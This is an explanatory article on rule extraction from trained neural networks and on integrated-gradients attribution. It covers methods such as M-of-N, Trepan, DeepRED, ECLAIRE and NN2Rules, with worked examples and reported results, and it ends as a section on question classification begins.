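# Extracting rules from trained neural networks: question types, word alignments and what they show about the computation

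## What does it mean to extract a rule from a trained network?

Rule extraction restates what a trained neural network has learned in a form that a person can read. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Looking at these numbers does not reveal why the network labels one loan application risky and another safe. A rule extractor takes such a network and produces a statement like "if the applicant has missed two payments and has no savings, the network answers 'risky'". The oldest methods date from the late 1980s. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) counted 81 methods for feedforward networks, the simplest kind, in which information passes in one direction from input to output.

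*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. A hospital may refuse to rely on a diagnostic network until its doctors can see what the diagnoses depend on. A biologist may care less about the predictions than about the pattern in the data behind them. Either could train a readable model from the start, but extraction is worth the trouble on some problems because networks predict better there.

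### What is inside the network

A network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation. The first layer holds the input, say one unit for age and one for income. The last layer holds the output, and the layers in between contain the hidden units. Every connection between two units has a weight. To get its activation, a unit multiplies each activation arriving from the layer before by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

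net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + bias

It then passes this sum through a fixed function. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net input)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually has one output unit per class, and its answer is the class whose unit has the highest activation.

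Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Some extraction methods depend on a different gradient, that of an output with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input feature.

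The arithmetic for one unit is easy to follow. Craven explained that a whole network is hard to understand partly because it has so many weights (hundreds or thousands in 1996, billions in a large language model now) and partly because of its hidden units. Hidden units combine features, so the effect of one input often depends on the values of the others. A concept that matters to a person may also correspond to a pattern across many hidden units rather than to any single one.

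Networks compute only with numbers, so a text network first converts each word into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a word embedding. Training adjusts these lists along with the weights, and words that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar lists. A rule such as "if the 212th number is above 0.3" might be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network, so rules for text networks usually have conditions on words and phrases.

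Most current text networks are transformers, whose characteristic operation is attention. At each position in a text, the network scores the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the position of "it" might give 0.7 of its weight to "cat" and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining words. The network computes these attention weights anew for every text, whereas its connection weights stay fixed after training. A component that performs attention is called an attention head. A transformer layer has several heads side by side, followed by ordinary units, and a transformer stacks many such layers. In a typical translation transformer, some heads also connect each word of the translation to the words of the source sentence.

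### A claim about every input

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives an exact definition. Write N(x) for the output of network N on input x. A rule pairs a condition φ on the input with a condition ψ on the output, and it applies to the network if

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)) for every input x.

The rule must hold for every input, so a single input that meets φ but whose output fails ψ makes it false. Ruling out such an input can take a great deal of computation in a large network.

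Craven worked through an example small enough to check by hand. The network has five true-or-false inputs, x₁ to x₅, coded as 1 and 0, and a single output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. It outputs 1 when its net input is above zero. Consider the rule "if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, the output is 1". The three named inputs contribute 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, and the bias brings the net input to 1. The other inputs, x₃ and x₄, can't lower it, so the rule holds. Without the condition on x₅, the net input can drop to −3, so the shorter rule is false. Two more rules cover the other cases where the output is 1: "x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true", and "x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false".

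These three rules can be combined into one. Each requires x₁ to be true and two of the following three conditions to hold: x₂ true, x₃ true, x₅ false. Let k be the number of these conditions that hold. When x₁ is true, the net input is 4k − 7, which is positive exactly when k is at least 2. When x₁ is false, the net input is never above −1. So the output is 1 exactly when x₁ is true and at least two of the three conditions hold.

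Craven pointed out that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete classes, because in the worst case the rules can list every combination of input values. With 20 true-or-false inputs, that list has more than a million entries. The open question for any real network is therefore whether a short set of rules can approximate it closely enough, and most extraction methods produce rules that hold for most inputs rather than all of them.

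Conditions come in several forms. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* lists if-then rules, M-of-N rules, decision trees and finite-state automata among those in use. Work on text and sequences has added others.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Intervals | If age is between 20 and 30 and income is below 15,000, the answer is "refuse". |
| Half-space | If twice the debt minus the income is above 5,000, the answer is "refuse". |
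| M-of-N | If at least two of fever, cough and fatigue are present, the answer is "flu". |
| Trigger phrase | If the question contains "how many", the answer is the class "number". |
| Automaton | Start in state A, switch between A and B at every 1, and accept the string if it ends in A. |
| Program | Go through the list, keep the largest number so far, and output it at the end. |

An interval rule tests each feature separately, while a half-space rule weighs several features against each other and so can follow a slanted boundary. Wurm shows that every interval rule is a special case of a half-space rule, and every half-space rule is a special case of an M-of-N rule. Each path from a decision tree's root to a leaf is an if-then rule, so decision trees add nothing new in principle. Trigger phrases are often less strict than the table suggests, since a phrase may push the network towards a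 class without guaranteeing it. The automaton in the table accepts strings with an even number of 1s. Automata suit recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item and carry an internal state. A program fits Wurm's definition as a family of rules, one for each possible result c, stating that if the program returns c on the input, the network outputs c.

### From one sentence to all sentences

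A word alignment is harder to fit under this definition. It is a set of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. For "the white house" and "la maison blanche", the links join "the" to "la", "white" to "blanche" and "house" to "maison". If someone extracts these links from a translation network, the link between "house" and "maison" is a claim that the network produced "maison" as the counterpart of "house" in this sentence. The claim doesn't extend to other sentences, so the alignment is at most a rule whose condition only one input meets.

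Counting alignment links across many sentences can produce a general rule. Suppose someone runs the network on 1,000 English sentences that contain "bank", and the links lead to "banque" in 900 of them and to "rive" in 100. The rule "if the source contains 'bank', the translation contains 'banque'" applies to many inputs, but it is false as stated because the 100 "rive" sentences are likely exceptions. If nearly all of them also contain "river", a better rule has the condition "contains 'bank' and not 'river'". Alignments can therefore be used to build rules about word choice, but those rules can fail even when every link is right.

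The same step separates local explanations from global ones. A local explanation covers the network's output on one input, and a global explanation covers its behaviour as a whole. Of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 are global and only 3 are local. By contrast, most attribution methods, which score how much each feature of one input contributes to the output, are local. A typical local method generates variations on the input, collects the network's outputs for them, and fits a small readable model to those outputs. One method in the review searches in this way for a short program that reproduces the network's decisions near a single input.

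*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) holds that local rules are more faithful to the network than global ones. This is plausible, since a straight line also fits a short stretch of a curve better than a long one, but a local rule doesn't indicate where it stops being accurate. In the 1990s, Craven used the terms differently, with "global" meaning rules about the whole network and "local" meaning rules about single units.

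### Using the weights or only the answers

Extraction methods also differ in how much of the network they examine. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the classification that most later reviews follow, which divides methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic.

A decompositional method finds rules for each hidden and output unit and then merges them. In an example from Craven, the output unit is on if any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit is on when x₁ and x₂ are true, the second when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and the third when x₅ is true. Substituting these conditions removes the hidden units: the output is on when x₁ and x₂ are true, or x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, or x₅ is true. The substitution works only if each unit is either on or off, but real activations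 are usually in between. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) multiplies the net input by a constant above 100 during training, so that the logistic function behaves almost like a switch. The method therefore can't explain a network that has already been trained without this constant.

A pedagogical method submits inputs to the network, records the outputs, and learns rules from those pairs, using the network as a teacher. It doesn't examine the network's internals, so it works on any model that produces outputs. Al Iqbal objects that this amounts to learning the same thing twice, since one could train the readable model directly on the original data. Craven's results for Trepan, a pedagogical method that produces decision trees, count against this objection. On problems where the network predicted better than ordinary decision trees, the extracted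 trees also predicted better than ordinary ones and were similar in size.

Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. DEDEC, for instance, first analyses the weights to find which inputs the output depends on, then uses this information to learn rules from the network's outputs.

The boundaries between these classes are unclear in practice. Al Iqbal fits a decision tree to every unit and calls the method eclectic, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues class other methods of that design as decompositional. They also class validity interval analysis, which tests a rule by passing ranges of activations through the network, as eclectic, whereas Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, classes it as pedagogical. Methods that extract automata fitted the existing classes so badly that Tickle and colleagues added a fourth class, compositional, for them in 1998. The labels do indicate what access a method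 needs. Someone who can only send inputs to a network and see its outputs has to use a pedagogical method.

### Accuracy, fidelity and the purpose of the exercise

Two scores recur throughout the field. Let h(x) be the correct answer for input x, N(x) the network's answer, and R(x) the answer that the extracted rules give. In Zhou's formulation,

accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

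with both probabilities taken over a set of test inputs. Accuracy compares the rules with the truth, and fidelity compares them with the network.

A network sorts 100 inputs into two classes and gets 90 right. A set of rules that gives the same answer as the network on 95 of those inputs has a fidelity of 95%, but its accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of the network and the rules is right on each of the five inputs where they differ. The rules' accuracy is therefore 85% if the network was right on all five, and 95% if it was wrong on all five.

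A rule can also have high fidelity without containing any information about this particular network. Because the network is right 90 times out of 100, an answer key that is always correct would have 90% fidelity, but it would predict none of the network's mistakes.

When a network gets an input wrong, the rules extracted from it cannot both give the correct answer (accuracy) and match the network's answer (fidelity). Zhou traced this conflict to two purposes that researchers had conflated. One is to replace the network with something readable that does the job well, and the other is to understand a network that will stay in use. Rules meant as a replacement should be judged by their accuracy on new cases, and they succeed if they beat the network. Rules meant for understanding must reproduce the network's answers, including its mistakes, though matching those answers does not by itself describe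 how the network arrives at them.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that there is no coherent halfway point between these two goals, and cites an experiment in which they conflicted. Bewley and co-workers had fitted decision trees to imitate car-driving controllers. The largest trees scored above 99.9% for fidelity on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes when driving. Small deviations can carry a car into situations that the original controller seldom meets, where agreement on the test data guarantees little. A fidelity score therefore applies only to inputs like those used to measure it.

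Measuring accuracy still helps when the aim is understanding, although Zhou calls accuracy useless for that purpose. It is useless only as a target to optimise. In the example of the 100 inputs, where the network makes ten mistakes, rules with 95% fidelity reproduce all ten if they are right on 85 inputs, but only five if they are right on 95. The less accurate rules are therefore more useful to someone who wants to know where the network goes wrong.

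## How are if-then rules read from a network's weights or its answers?

For example, a unit might have four yes-or-no inputs with weights 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 0.2. It switches on when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 7, which is equivalent to having a bias of −7. Any two of the first three inputs are enough, because they add up to at least 3.9 + 4.0 = 7.9. Any one of them falls short even with the fourth, because the sum is at most 4.1 + 0.2 = 4.3. The unit therefore computes the M-of-N rule "at least two of the first three inputs are true", and the fourth input never affects the result.

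### Counting inputs instead of listing subsets

The most direct algorithm tries every subset of the inputs. It starts with single inputs, none of which exceeds 7 here, then tries pairs, three of which do. Larger sets only add unnecessary conditions to one of those pairs, so the algorithm ends with three if-then rules. Four inputs have 16 subsets, but each extra input doubles the number, and 30 inputs have more than a billion. Even with a faster search, the list of rules can still be too long to read. For example, "at least 10 of these 20 inputs are true" becomes 184,756 if-then rules with ten conditions each.

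Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such searches often produced M-of-N patterns and designed an algorithm that looks for these patterns directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many of them are true.

The algorithm first clusters the weights entering a unit, repeatedly merging the two closest groups until no two lie within 0.25 of each other. In the example, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 form one group and 0.2 stays alone. The algorithm then replaces each weight with its group's average, which is 4.0 for the first group. That group can now contribute only 0, 4, 8 or 12, and adding 0.2 never changes whether the sum exceeds 7, so the algorithm removes the fourth input. In a rougher test, it also runs the training examples through the network with one group at a time set to zero,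 and removes any group whose absence never switches the unit on or off.

These changes can shift the point at which a unit switches on, so the algorithm retrains the biases while keeping the weights fixed. The resulting weights and biases translate directly into a rule. If the threshold is still 7, the unit is on when 4.0 times the number of true inputs exceeds 7, which means at least two of the three inputs must be true.

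Units with several groups of weights take more work. One of Towell and Shavlik's examples is on when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

Three combinations of inputs are enough: two from the first group (10.2), one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). Each combination becomes a rule. If a unit would need more than five rules, the algorithm leaves the weighted sum as it is. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs to a unit, rather than exponentially.

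The method assumes that units are almost fully on or off and that hidden units keep a known meaning. Towell and Shavlik translated an existing set of rules into a network, so that each hidden unit began as a named concept, and then trained the network to correct the rules. The names usually still fitted after training. A network that starts from random weights has no such names, and its units may not each have a single meaning.

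One of their tests concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The rules from the biological literature required exact matches and recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. The rules extracted after training were looser. One required at least three of five particular nucleotides in a region about 35 positions before the gene. The network had also learned to ignore the conditions about the twist of the DNA helix, so the extracted rules did not include them.

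On the training examples, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for a second DNA task. A subset search produced more than 300 rules for each task, and these matched the network 87% and 86% of the time. But where the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules reproduced its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the second task. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction removing weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. The rules are therefore a good replacement for the network, but they don't reliably show where it goes wrong.

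### Growing a tree from queries

The Trepan algorithm, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows decision trees without using the network's weights. It uses the network as an oracle that will label any input.

An ordinary tree learner divides its training examples at every split, so few are left to guide the lower splits. Trepan adds invented inputs and uses the network to label them. It draws each feature's value at random, according to how often values occur in the training data, and ensures that the input meets the conditions leading to the current branch. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 examples, real and invented, to choose each split. Because it draws each feature separately, an invented input may combine values that never occur together in real data, and part of the tree may describe the network's behaviour on such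 inputs.

Trepan expands the most promising branch first, using the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at branch n and fidelity(n) is how often the tree already agrees with the network there. A branch that receives 40% of inputs with 90% agreement scores 0.04. One that receives 10% with 50% agreement scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first.

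Each split can be an M-of-N test. Trepan finds the best single condition and then tries adding others, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For the unit at the start of this section, it could begin with "input 1", move to "both of inputs 1 and 2", and then reach "at least two of inputs 1, 2 and 3", which matches the unit exactly. Each test separates the two answers better than the last. A branch stops growing when further queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs that reach it get the same answer. Trepan also limits the number of splits, to 15 in the experiments, to keep the tree readable.

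Across four tasks, Trepan's trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% (promoters) and 95.9% (congressional voting records) of unseen examples. For heart disease, the network was right on 84.5% of patients, the Trepan tree on 81.8%, and a tree learned directly from the data by the standard C4.5 algorithm on 71.0%. In recognising protein-coding DNA, Trepan's trees had 10 splits on average and C4.5's had 155.

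### Why rules multiply from layer to layer

The M-of-N algorithm gives rules for each unit, which is manageable when the hidden units have names. Otherwise, the hidden units have to be removed from the rules. *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, does this for networks with several hidden layers. It starts at the output and learns a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. This might yield the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, the answer is class 1". For each condition in the rule, DeepRED then learns a tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. It repeats this down to the input and then substitutes the rules into one another.

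In an example that Zilke and colleagues took from an older method, the condition h₂ > 0.5 holds in three cases: when i₀ > 0.5, when i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ is a, and when i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ is b. If the condition on h₁ also had three cases, the rule for class 1 would become nine rules, one for each combination of cases.

The number of rules grows faster with each layer. Suppose every condition turns into three rules with two conditions each. One rule with two conditions then becomes 3² = 9 rules with four conditions each. One layer further down, each of those becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729 rules with eight conditions each. A third layer brings the total to almost 4.8 million. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions along the way, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

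Using the hidden layers does help DeepRED with some functions that are hard to learn from answers alone. Zilke and colleagues built a network that determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are true. Knowing any one input doesn't help predict the answer, so a tree learner that sees only inputs and answers needs all 256 combinations. The network's layers break the problem into smaller steps, and DeepRED extracted rules from it even though the training set held only 150 combinations.

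*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, which avoids the multiplication by translating whole rules instead of single conditions. For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE learns rules that lead from that layer's activations straight to the network's answer. It then takes the full condition of each rule, for example "h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6", and marks whether each training example meets it. Next, it learns rules that predict these marks from the input features. If it learns five such rules, those five replace the original rule, however many conditions the original had. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and decides by majority vote. With d hidden layers of at most m units and N training examples, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m.

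Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED and with a tree learner that was given only the inputs and the network's answers. The six tasks were an artificial one (XOR), two on breast cancer gene activity (MB-ER and MB-HIST), two on particle physics (MAGIC and MiniBooNE), and one on recognizing 26 letters. The figures are averages over five test rounds run on a laptop.

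| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity, rules, seconds | DeepRED: fidelity, rules, seconds | Tree from answers: fidelity, rules, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87, 4 | 88.1%, 9,150, 391 | 53.0%, 1, 0.2 |
| MB-ER | 94.7%, 48, 61 | 92.3%, 4,141, 329 | 93.0%, 22, 21 |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%, 30, 54 | 89.3%, 599, 523 | 89.3%, 13, 17 |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 396, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143, 708 | 85.4%, 58, 3 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.6%, 1,485, 2,931 | 86.4%, 263, 3,983 | 94.1%, 151, 87 |
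| Letters | 55.7%, 1,219, 473 | 4.1%, 16,203, 2,849 | 60.3%, 468, 5 |

ECLAIRE was faster than DeepRED on every task and had higher fidelity on all but MB-HIST, where the two tied. DeepRED's rule counts also varied enormously between rounds. On MiniBooNE, it produced fewer rules than ECLAIRE only because the experimenters pruned its trees heavily to keep runs from taking more than six hours.

The plain tree learner came within two percentage points of ECLAIRE on four tasks and did better on the letters task, each time with fewer rules and in less time. Only the XOR task shows a large benefit from looking inside the network. In that task, the answer depends on whether exactly one of the first two features is above one half, and the other eight features are irrelevant. Neither of the two features is informative alone, so the tree learner found no useful split and gave the same answer for every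 input. The network's hidden layers had already combined the two features, and ECLAIRE's rules rarely used any others.

MB-HIST is a weak test because 91.3% of its samples belong to one class. Always predicting that class would be more accurate than using ECLAIRE's 30 rules, which were right on 88.9% of samples.

### Rules that match the network exactly

All the methods described so far approximate the network. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) showed how to get a list of rules that agrees with a ReLU network on every input. It uses the fact that the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs within any region of inputs where no unit switches between outputting 0 and outputting its net input.

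Lal and Mithal's example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Colour is red or yellow, size is small, medium or big, and each value has its own input that is 1 or 0. The two hidden units are

n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

and the answer is "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ exceeds 1. For a red, medium tomato, n₁ = 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ = 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the sum is 2. A big red tomato gives the same result. For all four other combinations both units output 0. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "if the tomato is red and either medium or big, it is ripe".

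Where this calculation checked every combination, NN2Rules works through the network layer by layer. For each unit in the first layer, it finds conditions under which the unit is active or inactive and stores the weighted sum that applies under each. For the next layer, it combines these conditions, adds up the stored sums, and divides the cases again. Combining the conditions could cause the same multiplication as in DeepRED, so the features in every rule must appear in a fixed order, starting with the first. Two such rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so merging two lists of n rules gives at most 2n rules. However, a rule about the last feature alone must also include all the earlier ones, so it breaks up into many longer rules.

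Exact lists can be very long. Lal and Mithal extracted rules from networks with only nine hidden units and got between 182 rules, for judging whether a car is acceptable, and 12,802, for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. Memorising every high earner in the income training data would have taken 1,793 rules. Keeping only the extracted rules that applied to someone in the training data cut the income list to 553 rules and lowered its fidelity on test data to 99.2%. For the cars, the same step left 163 rules with 94.5% fidelity, but these reproduced only 54% of the network's mistakes. The removed rules covered unfamiliar cases, where a network is more likely to go wrong.

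NN2Rules accepts only categorical features, so Lal and Mithal sorted numerical features into three ranges before training. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass convert ReLU networks with continuous inputs exactly into decision trees. The trees' tests combine several features because the boundaries between a ReLU network's regions are usually slanted. The number of regions limits both methods. Nine ReLU units have at most 512 combinations of active and inactive units, and a hundred have about 10³⁰, although many of these may never occur.

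### Evolving a set of rules

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) returned to using only the network's answers and replaced the tree learner with an evolutionary search. (An older decompositional method has the same name.) The search keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each one by how often its answers match the network's. Over 200 generations, it combines rules from different sets and randomly changes thresholds, conditions and whole rules. When several rules apply to an input, their votes decide the answer, and a default rule covers inputs that no other rule matches.

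When matching was the only goal, the rule sets were unwieldy, averaging between 39 and 197 conditions on three medical tasks. Kodavanti and colleagues then added brevity as a second goal, and the search kept every rule set that no other set beat on both goals. The best-matching of these averaged between 1.5 and 14 conditions, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Kodavanti and colleagues report how often the rules were correct, but not their fidelity, which is how often they matched the network. Some of their figures still let us calculate or limit the fidelity. In one breast cancer experiment, the network trained on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of their ranges. On new patients like these, the network was always right and the rules were right 94.7% of the time, so the fidelity was also 94.7%. On patients with extreme measurements, the network was right 75.9% of the time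 and the rules 92.5%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 16.6% of these patients, so the fidelity was no higher than 83.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues see the rules' higher accuracy as a sign that they capture general principles, but a doctor who used the rules to learn how the network treats such patients would overestimate the network's accuracy.

They also tested the search without the original data, using random inputs from within the range of each feature and the network's answers as labels. Accuracy fell in most comparisons, for instance from 90.0% to 83.5% on typical heart patients. Many of the random inputs probably didn't resemble any real patient, but the rules still had to match the network on them.

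### Training a network so that its formula can be read off

Another option is to restrict the network during training so that every unit corresponds to a logical operation. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Its basic operations are

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

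x OR y = min(1, x + y)

NOT x = 1 − x.

A unit can compute AND and OR directly if its activation function leaves sums between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower sums to 0 and sets higher sums to 1. With two inputs and weights of 1, the unit computes AND if its bias is −1 and OR if its bias is 0.

The reading is exact only if all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every unit uses this activation function, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. If p of a unit's weights are 1 and n are −1, its bias must be either 1 − p, which makes the unit an AND, or n, which makes it an OR. In both cases, each input whose weight is −1 has a NOT in front of it. When every unit meets these conditions, the operations combine into one formula that is equivalent to the network.

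The condition on the bias excludes some simple rules. A unit with three inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes "at least two of three" on yes-or-no inputs, the rule from the start of this section. An AND would need a bias of −2 and an OR a bias of 0, so no single operation describes this unit. Leandro's procedure splits such a unit into a chain of two-input operations and keeps the closest chain, which only approximates the rule here. A network can express the rule exactly only with several units.

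Ordinary training doesn't produce whole-number weights, so Leandro compared three ways of getting them. Two round the weights at the end, which always gives whole numbers, but the resulting units often violate the bias condition. The third uses a different optimisation method and connections that add a layer's input to its output. It reached whole numbers in all ten runs on a puzzle called MONK-3 and in none of the ten runs on breast cancer data. Leandro reports that only one formula in all the experiments needed no approximation, although the published weights of a heart disease network also appear to meet the conditions.

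That one formula came from MONK-3, where the task is to classify robots by features such as body shape and jacket colour. It has the form NOT (body shape OR jacket colour), where each name stands for one particular value, and it was right on 97.2% of the test cases. It probably got the other 2.8% wrong because it lacks a condition, though Leandro attributes these errors to wrong labels in the data. Under the task's published definition, a robot qualifies if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if it has a green jacket and a sword. Of the 432 possible robots, 12 (2.8%) qualify only through the second condition. The formula could therefore exactly describe a network that had learned most of the rule.

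The restriction appears to reduce accuracy a lot. Leandro didn't train unrestricted networks for comparison, but results from other work allow a rough one. Averaged over ten runs, the best of the three training methods was right on 60.0% of cases in MONK-1 and 70.4% in MONK-2. Towell and Shavlik quote averages of 88.8% and 76.3% for about two dozen ordinary learning systems given the same number of training examples. Even on MONK-3, the restricted networks averaged only 71.4%. On the Cleveland heart disease data, their best average was 60.7%, against 84.5% for Craven and Shavlik's networks.

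Individual runs can do much better. One heart disease formula used 5 of the 22 inputs and was right on 85% of test patients. It can't have come from the ten runs in Leandro's comparison, because all ten runs with that training method scored 60.0%. Someone who trains many times may therefore find a good formula, but should test it on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

### What the methods assume

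| Method | What it needs from the network | Inputs | Match with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-of-N | Weights; units nearly on or off; named hidden units | Yes or no | Approximate |
| Trepan | Answers to invented inputs | Categories and numbers | Approximate |
| DeepRED, ECLAIRE | Activations in every hidden layer | Categories and numbers | Approximate |
| NN2Rules | Weights; ReLU or on-off units | Categories | Exact |
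| NeuroRule | Answers | Numbers and coded categories | Approximate |
| Łukasiewicz networks | Special training from the start | Values from 0 to 1 | Exact if every unit meets the conditions |

Nearly all the experiments used tables in which each column is a named feature, such as age, blood pressure or the nucleotide at a certain position. These names make the rules readable. Zilke and colleagues did include a network that recognises the handwritten digit 1 from 784 pixels, but a rule extracted from it tests the brightness of single pixels, and a person can't tell from such a rule what shape the network responds to.

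A table also keeps each feature in the same place. In text, a word can appear anywhere, and its effect depends on the words around it. Trepan's way of generating inputs would fail on text, because drawing each word of a sentence separately produces gibberish. The networks were also small. The largest one in the ECLAIRE experiments had 248 hidden units, yet extraction took 49 minutes and produced 1,485 rules. Methods for text classifiers, such as NeuroLogic, therefore have to find conditions that a reader can understand before building rules from them.

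## How can attribution reveal the phrases that tell a network what a question asks for?

Question classification is the task of predicting the type of answer a question requires, such as a number for "how many townships have a population above 50?" or a date for "when did the school open?" People who write rules by hand look for trigger phrases, such as "when" at the start of the question. A neural network can instead learn the task from examples, and it may pick up triggers that nobody has thought of, or wrong ones.

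One way to find these triggers is to score each word of a question by how much it contributed to the network's answer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for computing such scores, and used it to look for new question rules.

### Adding up gradients along a path

The simplest score for a feature is its value multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a linear model, this gives the feature's exact contribution. In a neural network it can go wrong, because the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the input. Take the function

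f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function equals x when x is below 1 and equals 1 otherwise. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and x gets a score of 0. Yet raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only input that could have caused this change.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, an uninformative input, and following a straight line to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

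IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the output to explain, such as the probability of the class "number", and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the baseline is 0, and the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

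In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m.

With five steps, the example has gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8. The score rises to 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.99 with 101.

Nobody knows the exact scores for a real network in advance, but the scores of all features must add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example this difference is 1, so a total of 0.8 means that five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Checking the total can't detect errors that cancel out between features.

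In a text network, the features are the numbers in each word's embedding. Adding up their scores gives one score for the word.

### Why this formula

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the formula by listing properties that any attribution should have and looking for methods that have them, rather than by comparing methods in experiments. They argued that experiments can't separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or an unnatural test. If someone deletes the highest-scoring pixels of an image and the output falls, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may not have been trained on images with holes in them.

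Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement in the example above. A feature that the network ignores must score zero. If one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same outputs on all inputs, so the scores can't depend on how a network computes its answer.

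Economists use the same mathematics to divide the cost of a project among its users, and one of their theorems implies that the only methods with these properties and completeness are those that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

Averaging over several paths can give different scores from integrated gradients, which uses one straight path. For example, suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller along the straight line. The Shapley–Shubik method changes one feature at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues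 call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, so the axioms don't fully determine which scores are right.

### Nine coloured questions

They trained a convolutional text classifier on WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about tables. This kind of classifier passes small filters over runs of neighbouring words. The baseline set every word's embedding to zeros. They then printed some questions with each word coloured red for a positive score, blue for a negative one and grey for a score near zero.

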